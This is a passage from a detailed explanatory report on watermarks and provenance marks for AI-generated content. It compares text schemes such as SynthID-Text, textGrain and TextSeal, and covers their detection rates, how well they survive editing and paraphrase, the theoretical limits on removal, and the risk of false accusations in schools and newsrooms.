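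Google and Meta disagree about which scheme gives the strongest signal. Dathathri and colleagues found the tournament easier to detect than Aaronson's scheme in text of the same length, particularly when the model had little choice. Fernandez and colleagues found that Aaronson's scheme gave the best balance between quality and detection when a model rewrote existing text. Sander and colleagues reported that TextSeal, which builds on Aaronson's scheme, outperformed SynthID-Text. The tests used different models, settings and detectors, and each company's results favour the approach it developed.

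### Why predictable text is hard to mark

All these schemes depend on entropy, which measures how uncertain the next word is at each step. The standard formula is H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each candidate word. Two equally likely words have an entropy of 0.69. If their probabilities are 99% and 1%, the entropy falls to 0.056, and if one word is certain, it is zero.

In Aaronson's scheme, the number r that belongs to the winning word averages 1/(1 + p), where p is the word's probability. For a word with a probability of 50%, that is 0.67, well above the average of 0.5 in unmarked text. For a word with a probability of 99%, the average is 0.503, so the word provides almost no evidence of a watermark. The tournament has the same problem. If all four candidates are "Berlin", "Berlin" wins whatever its scores are.

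Aaronson proved that the number of tokens his detector needs grows with 1/H², where H is the entropy, so halving the entropy requires text four times as long. Going from two equally likely words to a 99-to-1 choice would multiply the required length by about 150. A better statistical test reduces this increase. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, analysed a new way of scoring text marked with Aaronson's scheme, and his formula implies a factor of roughly 25 for the same change. But Lattimore notes that a distortion-free watermark is impossible when every word is certain.

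A list of prime numbers is an extreme example, since the model can choose hardly anything except the formatting. Anthropic's example is the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only one word can correctly follow "Principia". Proofreading also leaves little room for a watermark, which can exist only in the few words that Claude corrects. Code has to be exact too, although a programmer can often choose variable names and the wording of comments.

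Better models may make the problem worse. Dathathri and colleagues point out that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further.

Fernandez and colleagues had models rewrite existing programs with a watermark and found that the watermark was harder to detect when the model was larger. They used Aaronson's scheme and set the false positive rate at one in a thousand. With a Llama model of 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the detector found practically none of the programs, even when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more probable. With an 8-billion-parameter model at the highest temperature, it found 29% of the working programs, but only 71% of the programs worked. Rewriting a finished program probably leaves less freedom than writing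 a new one, so detection may work better in ordinary use.

The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice expect the 200-token threshold for marking text to fall as methods improve. Better statistical methods would help lower it, but some of that gain will disappear if new models also have fewer plausible choices for each word. The Commission's exemption for source code makes little difference, because detectors can seldom find a distortion-free watermark in code anyway.

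### Images, audio and video

Pictures and sound need a different technique, because people can't normally alter them by swapping words. Rijo explains that for SynthID's image watermark, Google trained an encoder neural network to add a faint pattern to a finished picture and a decoder neural network to read it. The decoder produces a score for whether the pattern is present and can also recover a short hidden message, which may distinguish one customer or deployment from another.

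Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use the same one for all its image generators, including future ones. It can also retrain the decoder to deal with new attacks without changing any generator. The encoder is harder to change, since Google wants to read the marks on pictures already in circulation.

This method always alters the picture, so it has no equivalent of a distortion-free text watermark. The pattern is easy to hide in a busy photograph, but it may show on a logo in flat colours or a nearly uniform background. Like predictable text, such images leave little room to hide a watermark, and Google leaves some of them unmarked.

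For audio, SynthID puts the watermark in the sound wave. For video, it marks the frames and the soundtrack separately, so Gemini's checking tool can find a watermark in ten seconds of the soundtrack but none in the frames.

### Does the watermark make text worse?

When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, many of Claude's users thought it would harm the output. The most prominent complaint was that it would spoil computer code, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026). In theory, a distortion-free watermark should not harm a single response. But software may not match the theory, and some schemes are not distortion-free, so experiments are needed to test whether watermarks harm the output.

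Google ran the largest experiment. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random share of Gemini users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. They compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on nearly 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

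This is good evidence that the watermark caused no obvious damage in real use, but weaker evidence about subtle damage. Each user saw one answer and had nothing to compare it with, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a poor indicator of whether a program contains a new bug. Google also ran the test itself and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the results for particular kinds of request.

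Dathathri and colleagues therefore added a smaller study that others can examine, using Gemma 7B, an open Google model. People compared its marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Sander and colleagues likewise found no perceptible difference in quality for TextSeal in 6,000 human comparisons across five languages. Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but its announcement gives no figures.

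### An independent test on two open models

Nemecek and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University tested SynthID-Text without a developer's involvement. Claude's users can't turn the watermark off, so the researchers used the public version of SynthID-Text, in its distortion-free setting, on two models that anyone can download, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times: once with the watermark, once without it using the same seed, and once without it using a different seed. The third answer served as a control, showing how much the text varies when only the seed changes. A watermark that changes the text no more than that is hard to call harmful. The researchers decided in advance how small a difference had to be to count as no real change.

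The watermark changed the perplexity of prose, a measure of how hard the text is for another language model to predict, by −0.3% on both models, well within the permitted 5%. On Llama, changing the seed changed perplexity more, by +1.5%. An AI judge also compared marked and unmarked answers without being told which was which. It chose the marked answer 50.1% of the time on one model and 51.5% on the other, with ties counted as half. The watermark did not affect prose more than an ordinary change of seed on either model.

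The results for code varied more. Each model attempted 364 programming problems ten times, and the researchers counted how many programs passed their tests.

| Model | Passed with watermark | Passed without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.8% | 61.4% | +0.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 63.8% | −3.1 points |

The loss on Llama is too large to be explained by chance, and changing the seed caused no comparable loss. The margin of error extends slightly past the researchers' five-point limit. So the users' worry about code had some basis, at least for one model, although a three-point loss is far from ruining the output. Nemecek and colleagues contrast this result with an earlier study, in which a distorting watermark lowered the share of working programs when it was applied to every token. Limiting that watermark to high-entropy tokens largely solved the problem.

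Detection was the bigger weakness. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector identified 39% of watermarked 200-token prose passages from each model. At 400 tokens, it identified 59% from Gemma and 56% from Llama. Srinivasan considered a 1% false positive rate too high for schools, and a stricter rate would lower these detection rates. A provider that marked every passage above the Code's 200-token threshold could therefore still miss most of the shortest ones with a detector like this one.

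The watermark was close to undetectable in code. Given one program with the watermark and one without, the detector's scores would have identified the watermarked one 55% of the time on Gemma and 57% on Llama, compared with 50% for guessing. One reason is that the programs were short, and on Gemma fewer than one in a hundred reached 200 tokens. Another is that the watermark often had nothing to act on, so 25% to 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without it.

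These detection rates are far below the 98.4% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reached at the same length, with a much lower false positive rate. They used an older and smaller model, so the two experiments aren't a fair comparison of the schemes. But their green lists also changed the model's probabilities, and the gap is consistent with the mathematical prediction that a watermark gives a weaker signal if it leaves those probabilities unchanged.

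### What the open models cannot settle

Nemecek and colleagues' results may not hold for Claude or Gemini, and the real figures could be better or worse. The detector in their experiment averaged the raw scores. Google also offers a detector that learns from examples of marked and unmarked text, and Dathathri and colleagues found that this kind performed better, so a company could achieve higher detection rates from the same watermark. But the leading models are much more capable than the two in the experiment, and if they are also more certain of each word, their watermarks will be fainter.

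The effects also depend on the watermark's settings. Anthropic's statement that only the source of randomness changes fits the distortion-free version, but the company has not published the watermark's strength or said whether the software turns it off below a certain level of entropy. Such a cutoff could protect code from the small loss seen on Llama, but it could also make the watermark even harder to detect. The experiment also used only English prompts and relied on an AI judge, whereas Google had used human judges.

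Outsiders can check a few of Anthropic's claims. Anyone can inspect Claude's text for hidden characters and count the tokens in a response, and Nemecek and colleagues report that both checks support the company's account. Testing whether the watermark affects quality would require pairs of answers from Claude with and without it. When Nemecek and colleagues wrote in September 2026, neither Anthropic nor Google had released any such pairs.

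## How well do marks survive editing and deliberate removal?

The detection rates given so far are for unaltered content. People often crop, compress, reword or translate what they share, and some want to hide where it came from. A mark that survives ordinary editing may still offer little protection against someone trying to remove it.

### Pictures, sound and video

Signed metadata is the most fragile mark because it depends on the exact bytes of the file. Even an unnoticeable change breaks the link between a Content Credential and its picture. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) explains that ordinary handling either strips the record or leaves one that no longer passes validation. The record lasts only if the software that makes the change supports C2PA and signs a new entry.

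People can recover a lost record if the developer keeps a copy online that they can find from the picture itself. The C2PA standard calls this link between picture and record a soft binding. It can be a watermark that carries a reference number for the record, or a fingerprint that someone looks up in a registry. In September 2026, C2PA's list of soft-binding methods had 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints.

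Developers usually choose the images, settings and competing methods when they test their own watermarks, so the published figures are hard to compare. Kazempourradi and colleagues, who work for Original Pictures Technologies, ran common tests on 12 openly available watermarking methods and 35 fingerprinting methods. They tested the watermarks against 32 routine changes, including compression, resizing, cropping and filtering.

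They fixed the permitted error rate first, because a false match attaches somebody else's history to a picture. In the stricter of their two watermark tests, the detector compares the hidden message with the expected one and allows a false match at most once in a million. For a 32-bit message, this requires at least 30 matching bits. For fingerprints, the strictest limit was one false match in ten million comparisons. At that rate, a search through ten million pictures would still produce one false match on average.

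At that limit, the best fingerprints recognised 75.5% of the altered pictures, using a registry of up to 98,985 images. The best one licensed for commercial use recognised 65%. When the researchers tried watermarks and fingerprints on the same altered copies, at least one of the two worked for 69% of the pictures. Fingerprints recovered more of the audio than watermarks did, but less of the video.

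The 69% figure depends on which changes the researchers chose and how severe they were, so it is not an estimate for pictures on the internet. The benchmark also left out closed systems such as SynthID and watermarks that a model adds while generating the picture. The benchmark does give a fair idea of what a small company could achieve with freely available tools, and nearly a third of the altered pictures went undetected by both methods.

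Some problems arose without any damage to the mark. The ordinary detector for TrustMark, a family of watermarks, reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version. Checking for an expected message avoids these false positives, but someone with an unfamiliar image may not know what message to expect. Some watermark bits also came out differently on two types of processor, because the processors converted colours slightly differently.

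Video compression predicts each frame from its neighbours and discards faint detail, which can include the watermark. WavMark, an audio watermark, hides up to 32 bits in each second of sound. Its developers reported that only 0.48% of bits were wrong after ten kinds of alteration. Their test clips lasted 10 to 20 seconds and were mainly speech, so the result may not apply to music.

The evidence on deliberate removal is less encouraging than these tests, which measured how watermarks cope with ordinary distribution. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof by Zhao and colleagues that attackers can remove invisible watermarks from pixels. They also cite experiments by Jiang and colleagues in which changes less visible than ordinary JPEG compression defeated the detectors. So a watermark that withstands compression may still fail against a subtler change designed to remove it.

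### OpenAI's figures for text

OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, the announcement, calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". The test results in the technical report OpenAI published at the same time support this description.

Li Xiang, the report's first author, used a sentence about the weather to explain the method to 樊 (2026) in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose the model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half of all keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely, so the watermark is distortion-free in the usual sense. With any one key, the software still chooses at random but favors one word, and the detector looks for that bias. By contrast, in the basic version of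 Aaronson's scheme, the key and the preceding words fully determine the choice.

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer passages. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages, at a target false positive rate of 1%. For mathematics, which allows less choice of words, OpenAI described the detection rates as "substantially lower" but gave no percentages in the text of its announcement.

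Editing matters even more. In another test, OpenAI's detector found 92% of unedited passages. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut that to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. These passages were 400 tokens long, according to both 樊 and iMagazine's *OpenAI znakuje tekst w ChatGPT pod unijny bat* (2026). The EU's Code of Practice starts to require a watermark at 200 tokens, and the result would presumably be worse for passages that short.

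Anthropic says its watermark should survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. It has published no figures comparable to OpenAI's, and Claude uses a different watermark, so OpenAI's percentages may not apply to it. In OpenAI's test, changing 10% of the words, which many people would call light editing, raised the share of missed passages from 8% to 34%. The mark was mostly gone once a quarter of the words had been replaced, which is far short of a complete rewrite and would leave most sentences recognisable.

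Translation is closer to a full rewrite, because it replaces nearly every word. Rijo reports that textGrain's signal mostly disappears when someone translates or rewords the text. If the translation tool has its own watermark, the new text may carry that one instead. Quoting only part of an answer also weakens the evidence, even if the quoted words are unchanged, because the passage is shorter.

A European Commission (2026) study, published in May, called existing techniques for marking text "promising". It defined robustness as a technique's maturity and its resilience to editing. Maturity and resilience are worth separating, because a technique can be mature enough to run in ChatGPT and still lose most of its signal when a quarter of the words change.

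### Why a few changed words do so much damage

Replacing a quarter of the words spoils most of the evidence of the watermark. Each seed comes from the preceding words, so one replacement spoils the evidence at its own position and at several positions after it.

Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give a formula for this. Let δ be the share of tokens that somebody replaces, and h the number of preceding tokens that go into each seed. A position still provides evidence only if its own token and all h tokens before it are unchanged. If the replacements fall independently of one another, the surviving share is

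ρ = (1 − δ)^(h + 1)

With h = 4, as in SynthID-Text, replacing 10% of the tokens leaves 59% of the evidence, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

The effect on detection is larger still, because the detector can't identify which positions have survived and has to average over all of them. It therefore needs a text 1/ρ² times as long to reach the same level of confidence. If it could ignore the damaged positions, it would need a text only 1/ρ times as long.

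| Tokens replaced | Evidence left (h = 4) | Length needed for the same confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 59% | 2.9 times |
| 25% | 24% | 18 times |

In a simulation, Delbianco and colleagues found that ignoring this difference makes a watermark seem to withstand almost twice as much editing as it does. They also found that texts of around 200 tokens, the Code's threshold, may be too short for a firm conclusion after ordinary editing. A company can therefore be required to mark a passage that its detector won't recognise after the user polishes it.

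The formula roughly matches OpenAI's results for textGrain. If h = 4 and the scores follow a bell curve, a detector that finds 92% of unedited passages should find about 45% after a 10% change and 7% after a 25% change. OpenAI measured higher rates, 66% and 17%, which a shorter sequence of preceding words would explain.

Shorter sequences make a watermark more durable but cause more repetition. With h = 1, a 10% change leaves 81% of the evidence, compared with 59% when h = 4. The formula also assumes that changes are spread evenly through the text, whereas editors often rewrite one paragraph and leave the next alone. A detector that examines passages separately might still find the evidence in the untouched paragraph.

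The main schemes share this weakness. Claude's watermark inherits it from SynthID-Text, and textGrain has it too because, despite its different design, it also takes its seeds from the preceding words.

### Results that look better, and rewording that is worse

Researchers often report robustness as the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. This measure can make watermarks seem more robust than they are. *ByteMark* (2026) tested several watermarks after randomly deleting 15% of the words or inserting a similar number of tokens. The AUC stayed above 0.95 for most of them, including SynthID and green lists.

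A school or newsroom, however, has to choose a threshold and accept the resulting errors. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 detects only 50% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. *ByteMark* warns that a high AUC after editing does not guarantee a high detection rate at a threshold set on clean text.

*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026) reports both measures for models that can fill in the words of a text in varying order instead of from left to right. After random deletions, insertions or substitutions affecting 20% of the tokens, the study's new watermark kept an AUC above 96%. After another AI model paraphrased the responses, the detectors for every watermark tested found only 2.2% to 8.5% of them at a false positive rate of 1%, which is little better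 than flagging texts at random.

*ClockMark* (2026) describes a more robust watermark, which hides a 32-bit message in the text. In tests on 500 texts of 200 tokens each, the detector found 73% after automatic rewriting, at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 48% for the best competing scheme. It found 99% after random deletion of 10% of the tokens and 60% after deletion of half of them. Substituting tokens reduced detection more than deleting the same proportion.

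These two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the models, prompts and rewriting differed. They do suggest that some watermarks, at some strengths, can survive rewording. But someone who wants to remove a mark can reword the text again, or more heavily, and a test with a single round of rewriting is little evidence of whether the mark would survive that.

### What a stronger signal costs

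A developer could make the mark easier to find by strengthening the signal. With green lists, a larger bonus for green words distorts the text further. A distortion-free watermark avoids this distortion, but a stronger influence from the key makes the answers less random.

With TextGrain, OpenAI sets an explicit limit on the share of each word's entropy that the key may use up. In Li's example, the choice between "warm" and "cold" has an entropy of 0.69. After the key tilts the odds to 70:30, the entropy is 0.61, so the watermark has used 0.08, or about 12%.

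*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), Meta's successor to TextSeal, proves that this budget also limits detection, because no distortion-free scheme can obtain more evidence from a word than the entropy it removes. Evidence is measured on a logarithmic scale, on which odds of 1,000 to 1 correspond to ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. A watermark that used all the entropy of a 50:50 choice could reach those odds in about ten words, while one that used 12% of it would need at least 84. Real text requires more words because few word choices are that open.

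A developer that wants to detect its watermark reliably in shorter texts has to give up some variety in the answers. Variety matters, for example, when a company generates many answers to one question and chooses the best.

Speed is another constraint. Many companies use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. A token that replaces a rejected draft may lose the watermark or follow a different key. Sander and colleagues measured the damage on an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, using 200-token answers and a false positive rate of 0.1%:

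| Watermark | Ordinary generation | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

OpenAI combines textGrain with speculative decoding in its own way. In the same test, its method kept detection at 84%, but the large model accepted fewer drafts, so each round produced 5% fewer tokens.

TextGrain did better here than in OpenAI's own test, where the detector found about 80% of psychology passages of the same length, even with a much looser error limit. SynthID-Text also did far better than in Nemecek and colleagues' experiment, where the detector found 39% at a false positive rate of 1%. The model and its settings evidently matter as much as the choice of watermark. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December, reports that the company's scheme beat SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2, finding 91% to 95%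 of 256-token answers at a target false positive rate of 0.1%. As in the earlier comparisons, the company that ran the test found that its own scheme performed best.

The budget also affects robustness, because a weaker signal can survive less editing before it becomes undetectable. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, worked out how much of the watermark must survive in a long, edited text for detection to work. Let n be the number of tokens, ε the share of positions that still carry the watermark, and Δ the probability that the next token is not the most likely one. The total signal is roughly proportional to nεΔ, while chance variation grows with √n, so detection requires εΔ to be well above 1/√n.

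Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that no detector can do better than this for the basic version of textGrain. For Aaronson's scheme, a good detector needs only ε²Δ to be well above 1/n, which is easier to meet than textGrain's condition when the text is predictable. In a 10,000-token document where the model's most likely word has a probability of 90% at each step, about 10% of the positions must keep the watermark under textGrain, but only about 3% under Aaronson's scheme, ignoring constant factors.

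They trace this disadvantage to a detail of textGrain's construction and show that another scheme could keep the same amount of randomness without it. The result concerns very long texts and doesn't give the error rate for a student's 800-word essay, but it suggests that OpenAI could improve textGrain's robustness without making ChatGPT's answers more repetitive.

Another idea is to put the mark in the text's meaning, which rewording leaves roughly unchanged. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026) tried this by pushing a model's internal activity in a secret direction while it wrote, then looking for traces of that direction in the finished text. At the same level of fluency, the mark was never easier to detect than a green-list watermark. It became as easy to detect only when the text was several times harder for a language model to predict, a sign of much less natural writing. Li also sees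 meaning-based watermarks as a possible way forward but told 樊 that they face many technical problems.

### Can any watermark resist removal?

The failures described so far belong to particular schemes, and a better one might avoid them. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves, under two assumptions, that no scheme can produce a "strong" watermark, meaning one that nobody with realistic computing power can remove without noticeably damaging the content.

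The first assumption is that the attacker can tell whether a changed version is still a good response to the original request. The second is that the attacker can produce variants that have a reasonable chance of being as good as the previous version and that can lead, step by step, to a wide range of other good responses. A text in which every word had to stay the same would not satisfy the second assumption, but such a text also has too little entropy to hold a watermark.

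The argument is that a detector that rarely flags unmarked content must leave all but a small minority of the possible good responses unmarked. An attacker who can move freely among good responses will therefore eventually reach an unmarked one. A more sophisticated watermark doesn't help, because this is true of any watermark with a low false positive rate. The attacker doesn't need the key, the detector, or knowledge of which scheme the developer used, so secrecy may slow attacks but can't guarantee that the watermark survives them.

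The assumptions are easier to satisfy for a single paragraph than for long, specialised work. Judging whether a paragraph still answers a question is usually easier than writing it, and many people now have access to a capable AI model without a watermark. In long, specialised work, a small change can introduce an error that the attacker fails to notice. The attacker could still remove the mark, but the work might be worse as a result.

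Delbianco and colleagues stress that the theorem leaves much open. It does not show that every watermark in use is worthless or that removal is always easy, and it doesn't cover people who never try to remove the mark or who lack the patience or skill to do it well. A developer cannot honestly promise that its mark will survive every change that leaves the content intact, but it can still make measurable promises about particular kinds of editing, such as a detection rate after a stated number of word changes.

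A second theorem limits detectors in a different way. Sadasivan and colleagues compare the texts that two sources produce, such as a marked model and human writers. Let d be the total variation distance between the sources, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Then, for any detector,

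AUC ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2

With d = 0.2, for example, no detector can have an AUC above 0.68, and an AUC of 0.95 requires d to be at least about 0.68. A watermark helps by moving the model's output away from human writing in a way that only the key reveals, and editing moves it back. The formula does not give the distance a particular edit moves it, so that has to be measured in experiments. Unlike the result of Zhang and colleagues, the limit applies even when nobody is trying to evade detection.

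Francati and colleagues (2025) treat a watermark as a string of symbols hidden in the content. They use coding theory, the mathematics of sending messages through noise, to work out what fraction of the symbols an attacker can change before detection becomes impossible. If each symbol has q possible values, the limit is 1 − 1/q, which is one half for a watermark made of zeros and ones.

The limit exists because if somebody replaces every symbol with a random one, no detector can distinguish the result from content that never carried a mark. A share of 1/q of the symbols will still match the original by chance, and the rest will differ. Below the limit, detection is possible in principle if the hidden string is long enough.

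A well-designed code can therefore tolerate very heavy damage. But the code's symbols are not the same as the words or pixels that a person edits. In a text watermark, changing one word can disturb the symbols at several positions, and the signal at each position is already faint, which is why textGrain can lose most of its detectability when only a quarter of the words have changed.

### Accidents and determined removers

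Every mark has weaknesses, so developers combine several kinds, which OpenAI calls a "layered" approach. This makes sense as a defence against accidental damage, because the layers fail for different reasons. A screenshot destroys metadata but usually preserves enough of the pixels for a watermark detector. Heavy compression may ruin a watermark while a fingerprint still matches.

Suppose ordinary sharing destroys the metadata in 60% of copies and the watermark in 20%. If the two losses are independent, only 12% of copies lose both. In practice they are not fully independent, because a picture that has been shared many times is more likely to have lost both. Still, Kazempourradi and colleagues found that watermarks and fingerprints failed on different copies often enough to make combining them useful.

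樊 points out that metadata and watermarks have almost opposite weaknesses when text is in a file. Rewording the document can remove the watermark but leave the metadata, while copying the words into an email removes the metadata but keeps the watermark. An answer in a chat window has only the watermark, and watermarks are weakest in text.

Layers can also interfere with one another. In the October benchmark, adding a watermark changed 62% of the pictures enough that one standard fingerprint no longer matched the original. A developer that uses both should therefore compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark. Each layer also adds false positives. If two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of unmarked items, a system that accepts either result could wrongly flag almost 2%.

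Accidental damage affects the layers more or less at random, but someone who wants to hide a picture's origin can attack each in turn. Stripping metadata takes no special knowledge, so metadata adds almost no protection against such a person, and the protection is only as good as the watermark. Adding a second watermark may make removal harder, but the theorem of Zhang and colleagues still applies, because it covers any watermarking scheme, including two watermarks with one combined detector.

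A developer's log or registry of fingerprints is harder to attack directly, because it is stored on a server and not in the file. But if the developer loosens the match to catch heavily altered copies, more pictures that only look similar will also match. Near-identical photographs from a product catalogue already caused most of the false matches in the benchmark.

Li told 樊 that textGrain can mainly catch people who copy AI text and pass it on unchanged, and that it will struggle with carefully reworked text. He expects attackers and defenders to keep competing after OpenAI open-sources the method, as it plans to do.

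## Whom can a mark harm?

If a detector misses a watermark, people who wanted to know where the content came from lose out. Reporting a watermark can also harm someone who has broken no rule.

### False accusation

Suppose a university tests 10,000 essays with a detector that finds 80% of watermarked essays and has a false positive rate of 1%, roughly what OpenAI reported for short psychology passages. If 1,000 essays are watermarked, the detector finds 800 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 9,000, so a positive result is right about 90% of the time. If only 100 are watermarked, the detector finds 80 and wrongly flags 99, so a positive result is right only about 45% of the time.

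The detector is equally good in both cases, but the number of students who used the AI differs, and the university doesn't know that number when it runs the test. A positive result is therefore weakest as evidence in classes where the fewest students used the AI.

The university can reduce false accusations by requiring a stronger signal, but it will then miss more marked essays. The table shows the effect when 100 of the 10,000 essays carry a watermark, assuming that the scores of marked and unmarked essays follow bell curves of equal spread.

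| False positive rate | Marked essays found (of 100) | Essays wrongly flagged (of 9,900) | Chance that a positive result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 53 | 10 | 84% |
| 0.01% | 29 | 1 | 97% |

Lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% avoids flagging 89 innocent students but lets 27 more watermarked essays through. That looks like a good trade if a positive result starts a disciplinary case. The lower rate matters less if the result only prompts a teacher to ask the student about the essay.

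Longer essays make the choice easier. Under the same assumptions, doubling the length would raise the detection rate at 0.1% from 53% to about 92%. The real gain may be somewhat smaller, because doubling the length helped less in OpenAI's test than the bell curves predict.

The best defence of watermarks against this objection is that their error rate can be calculated and adjusted. Li Chen and Kim, who propose their own watermark, calculate that its detector would wrongly flag fewer than 0.011% of 100-word human texts, and that the rate falls exponentially as texts get longer. Classifiers based on style come with no such guarantee. But the calculation treats unmarked text as random, which real writing isn't.

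Small false alarm rates also add up over many essays. If the errors are independent, a student who submits 40 essays during a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm at a rate of 1% per essay, and a 4% chance at 0.1%.

Universities have already had trouble with classifiers. *Watermark in the Classroom* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023 and that other universities soon followed. In an OpenAI survey mentioned by the software developer Willison (2024), 69% of ChatGPT users believed that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations. A freelance writer who disproves such an accusation may still lose the client and future referrals, as a reader commented on *Watermarking AI output, again*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log.

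Delbianco and colleagues suggest that detectors should give one of three answers: "watermark supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". The developer would set one limit on how often the detector attributes unmarked text to its model, and another on how often it rules out text that is marked. Any result too uncertain for either answer would count as inconclusive. Google's published text detector already has an "uncertain" result. For a short essay that the student has edited, "inconclusive" may often be the only justified answer, which makes the detector less useful but also less likely to cause harm.

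### Human work that carries an AI mark

A person's own writing can carry a genuine watermark if an AI edited or translated it. Flagging that text is not a false positive, because the watermark is there, but anyone who concludes that an AI wrote it is mistaken.

Claude's watermark cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive" and lists proofreading, translating, summarising and converting files as ways human work can acquire one. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the case of communications staff who use Claude to tidy or translate press releases that people drafted. The risk is greater for translation than for light proofreading.

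If a student writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the translation carries a strong watermark, although all the ideas are the student's. Another student who asks Claude for a complete essay and then rewrites it from start to finish may end up with an unwatermarked essay in which all the ideas are Claude's.

A more detailed result would not solve this. Detectors compute a score before they give a verdict, but the score is not a reliable measure of how much of the text the AI wrote. A middling score could come from a person's essay that Claude partly rewrote, Claude's essay that a person revised, a short passage, or a subject that allows little choice of words. Nemecek and colleagues note that researchers have published few error rates for text that mixes human and AI writing.

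Xie and colleagues tested watermark detection for a class where the teacher allows AI to correct grammar but not to write content. They had two small open models edit existing student essays and add a watermark, then ran a detector on the original and edited versions. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of unmarked texts, the detector flagged 4% of the untouched essays and 25.5% of those with permitted grammar corrections. A teacher who relied on that threshold would wrongly suspect about a quarter of the students who used AI only as allowed.

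Their remedy is to compare each new essay with past essays whose authors followed the same rules. Let n be the number of past essays, and k the number of those whose watermark signal is at least as strong as the new essay's. The teacher calculates

u = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

and flags the essay only if u is no higher than the false positive rate the teacher is willing to accept. Suppose there are 99 past essays and two have a signal at least as strong. Then u is 3/100, so the teacher would flag the new essay at a limit of 5% but not at 1%. In the simulation, this method flagged 4.69% of the essays that followed the rules, at a limit of 5%.

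The method measures whether the student used more AI than the rules allow, which is what the teacher cares about, but it needs many comparable essays. With 19 past essays, u can never fall below 5%, and a limit of one in a thousand requires at least 999. For small classes, Xie and colleagues offer a version that pools essays from several assignments, but it works only if the assignments are similar enough. The method would also miss a student who broke the rules but left no stronger signal than the permitted help does.

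Outside the classroom, the same problem arises when someone turns a hidden mark into a public label. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, accept that watermarks are useful against bots and spam, where nobody shapes the individual messages. They object to using watermarks to label work "AI-generated" when people and AI made it together.

One of their examples is an artist who paints by hand over an AI-made picture. If the watermark survives, the label omits the artist's work, and if it doesn't, the AI's part goes unlabelled. Another is a newsroom that uses AI to transcribe interviews, summarise background documents and suggest headlines, while its editors choose, rewrite and check what they publish. A single label on the article wouldn't show readers which of these things the AI did.

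Germani and Spitale also discuss *Hypnocracy*, a book that the Italian writer Andrea Colamedici published under the invented name Jianwei Xun. He later explained that he had produced some passages with ChatGPT and Claude and mixed them into his own writing, and that nobody could clearly separate the two. They would replace the label with a short statement of how the author used AI and who checked the result.

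Such a statement is more informative than a label, but it relies on the author's honesty. Someone who copied a whole article from a chatbot could claim to have used it only for editing, and a watermark might be the only evidence against the claim.

The disagreement also depends on what the reader wants to know. Germani and Spitale argue that the author is whoever directs the work and takes responsibility for it, just as a historian remains the author after a copy-editor improves the prose. That standard is reasonable for a newspaper article but less convincing for a school essay, where the teacher wants to know whether the student can write.

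EU law partly supports their argument, since it exempts human-reviewed text from the labelling duty. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that the review must involve real judgment about the content, not just a grammar check, and advises companies to document the review. The newsroom in the example would therefore not need to label its article, but the hidden watermark would remain, and a critic with access to the detector could still call the article AI-generated.

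### Do marks treat everyone equally?

In a 2024 statement quoted by Language Log, OpenAI warned that a text watermark could disproportionately affect some groups, for example by stigmatizing AI as a writing aid for people whose first language isn't English.

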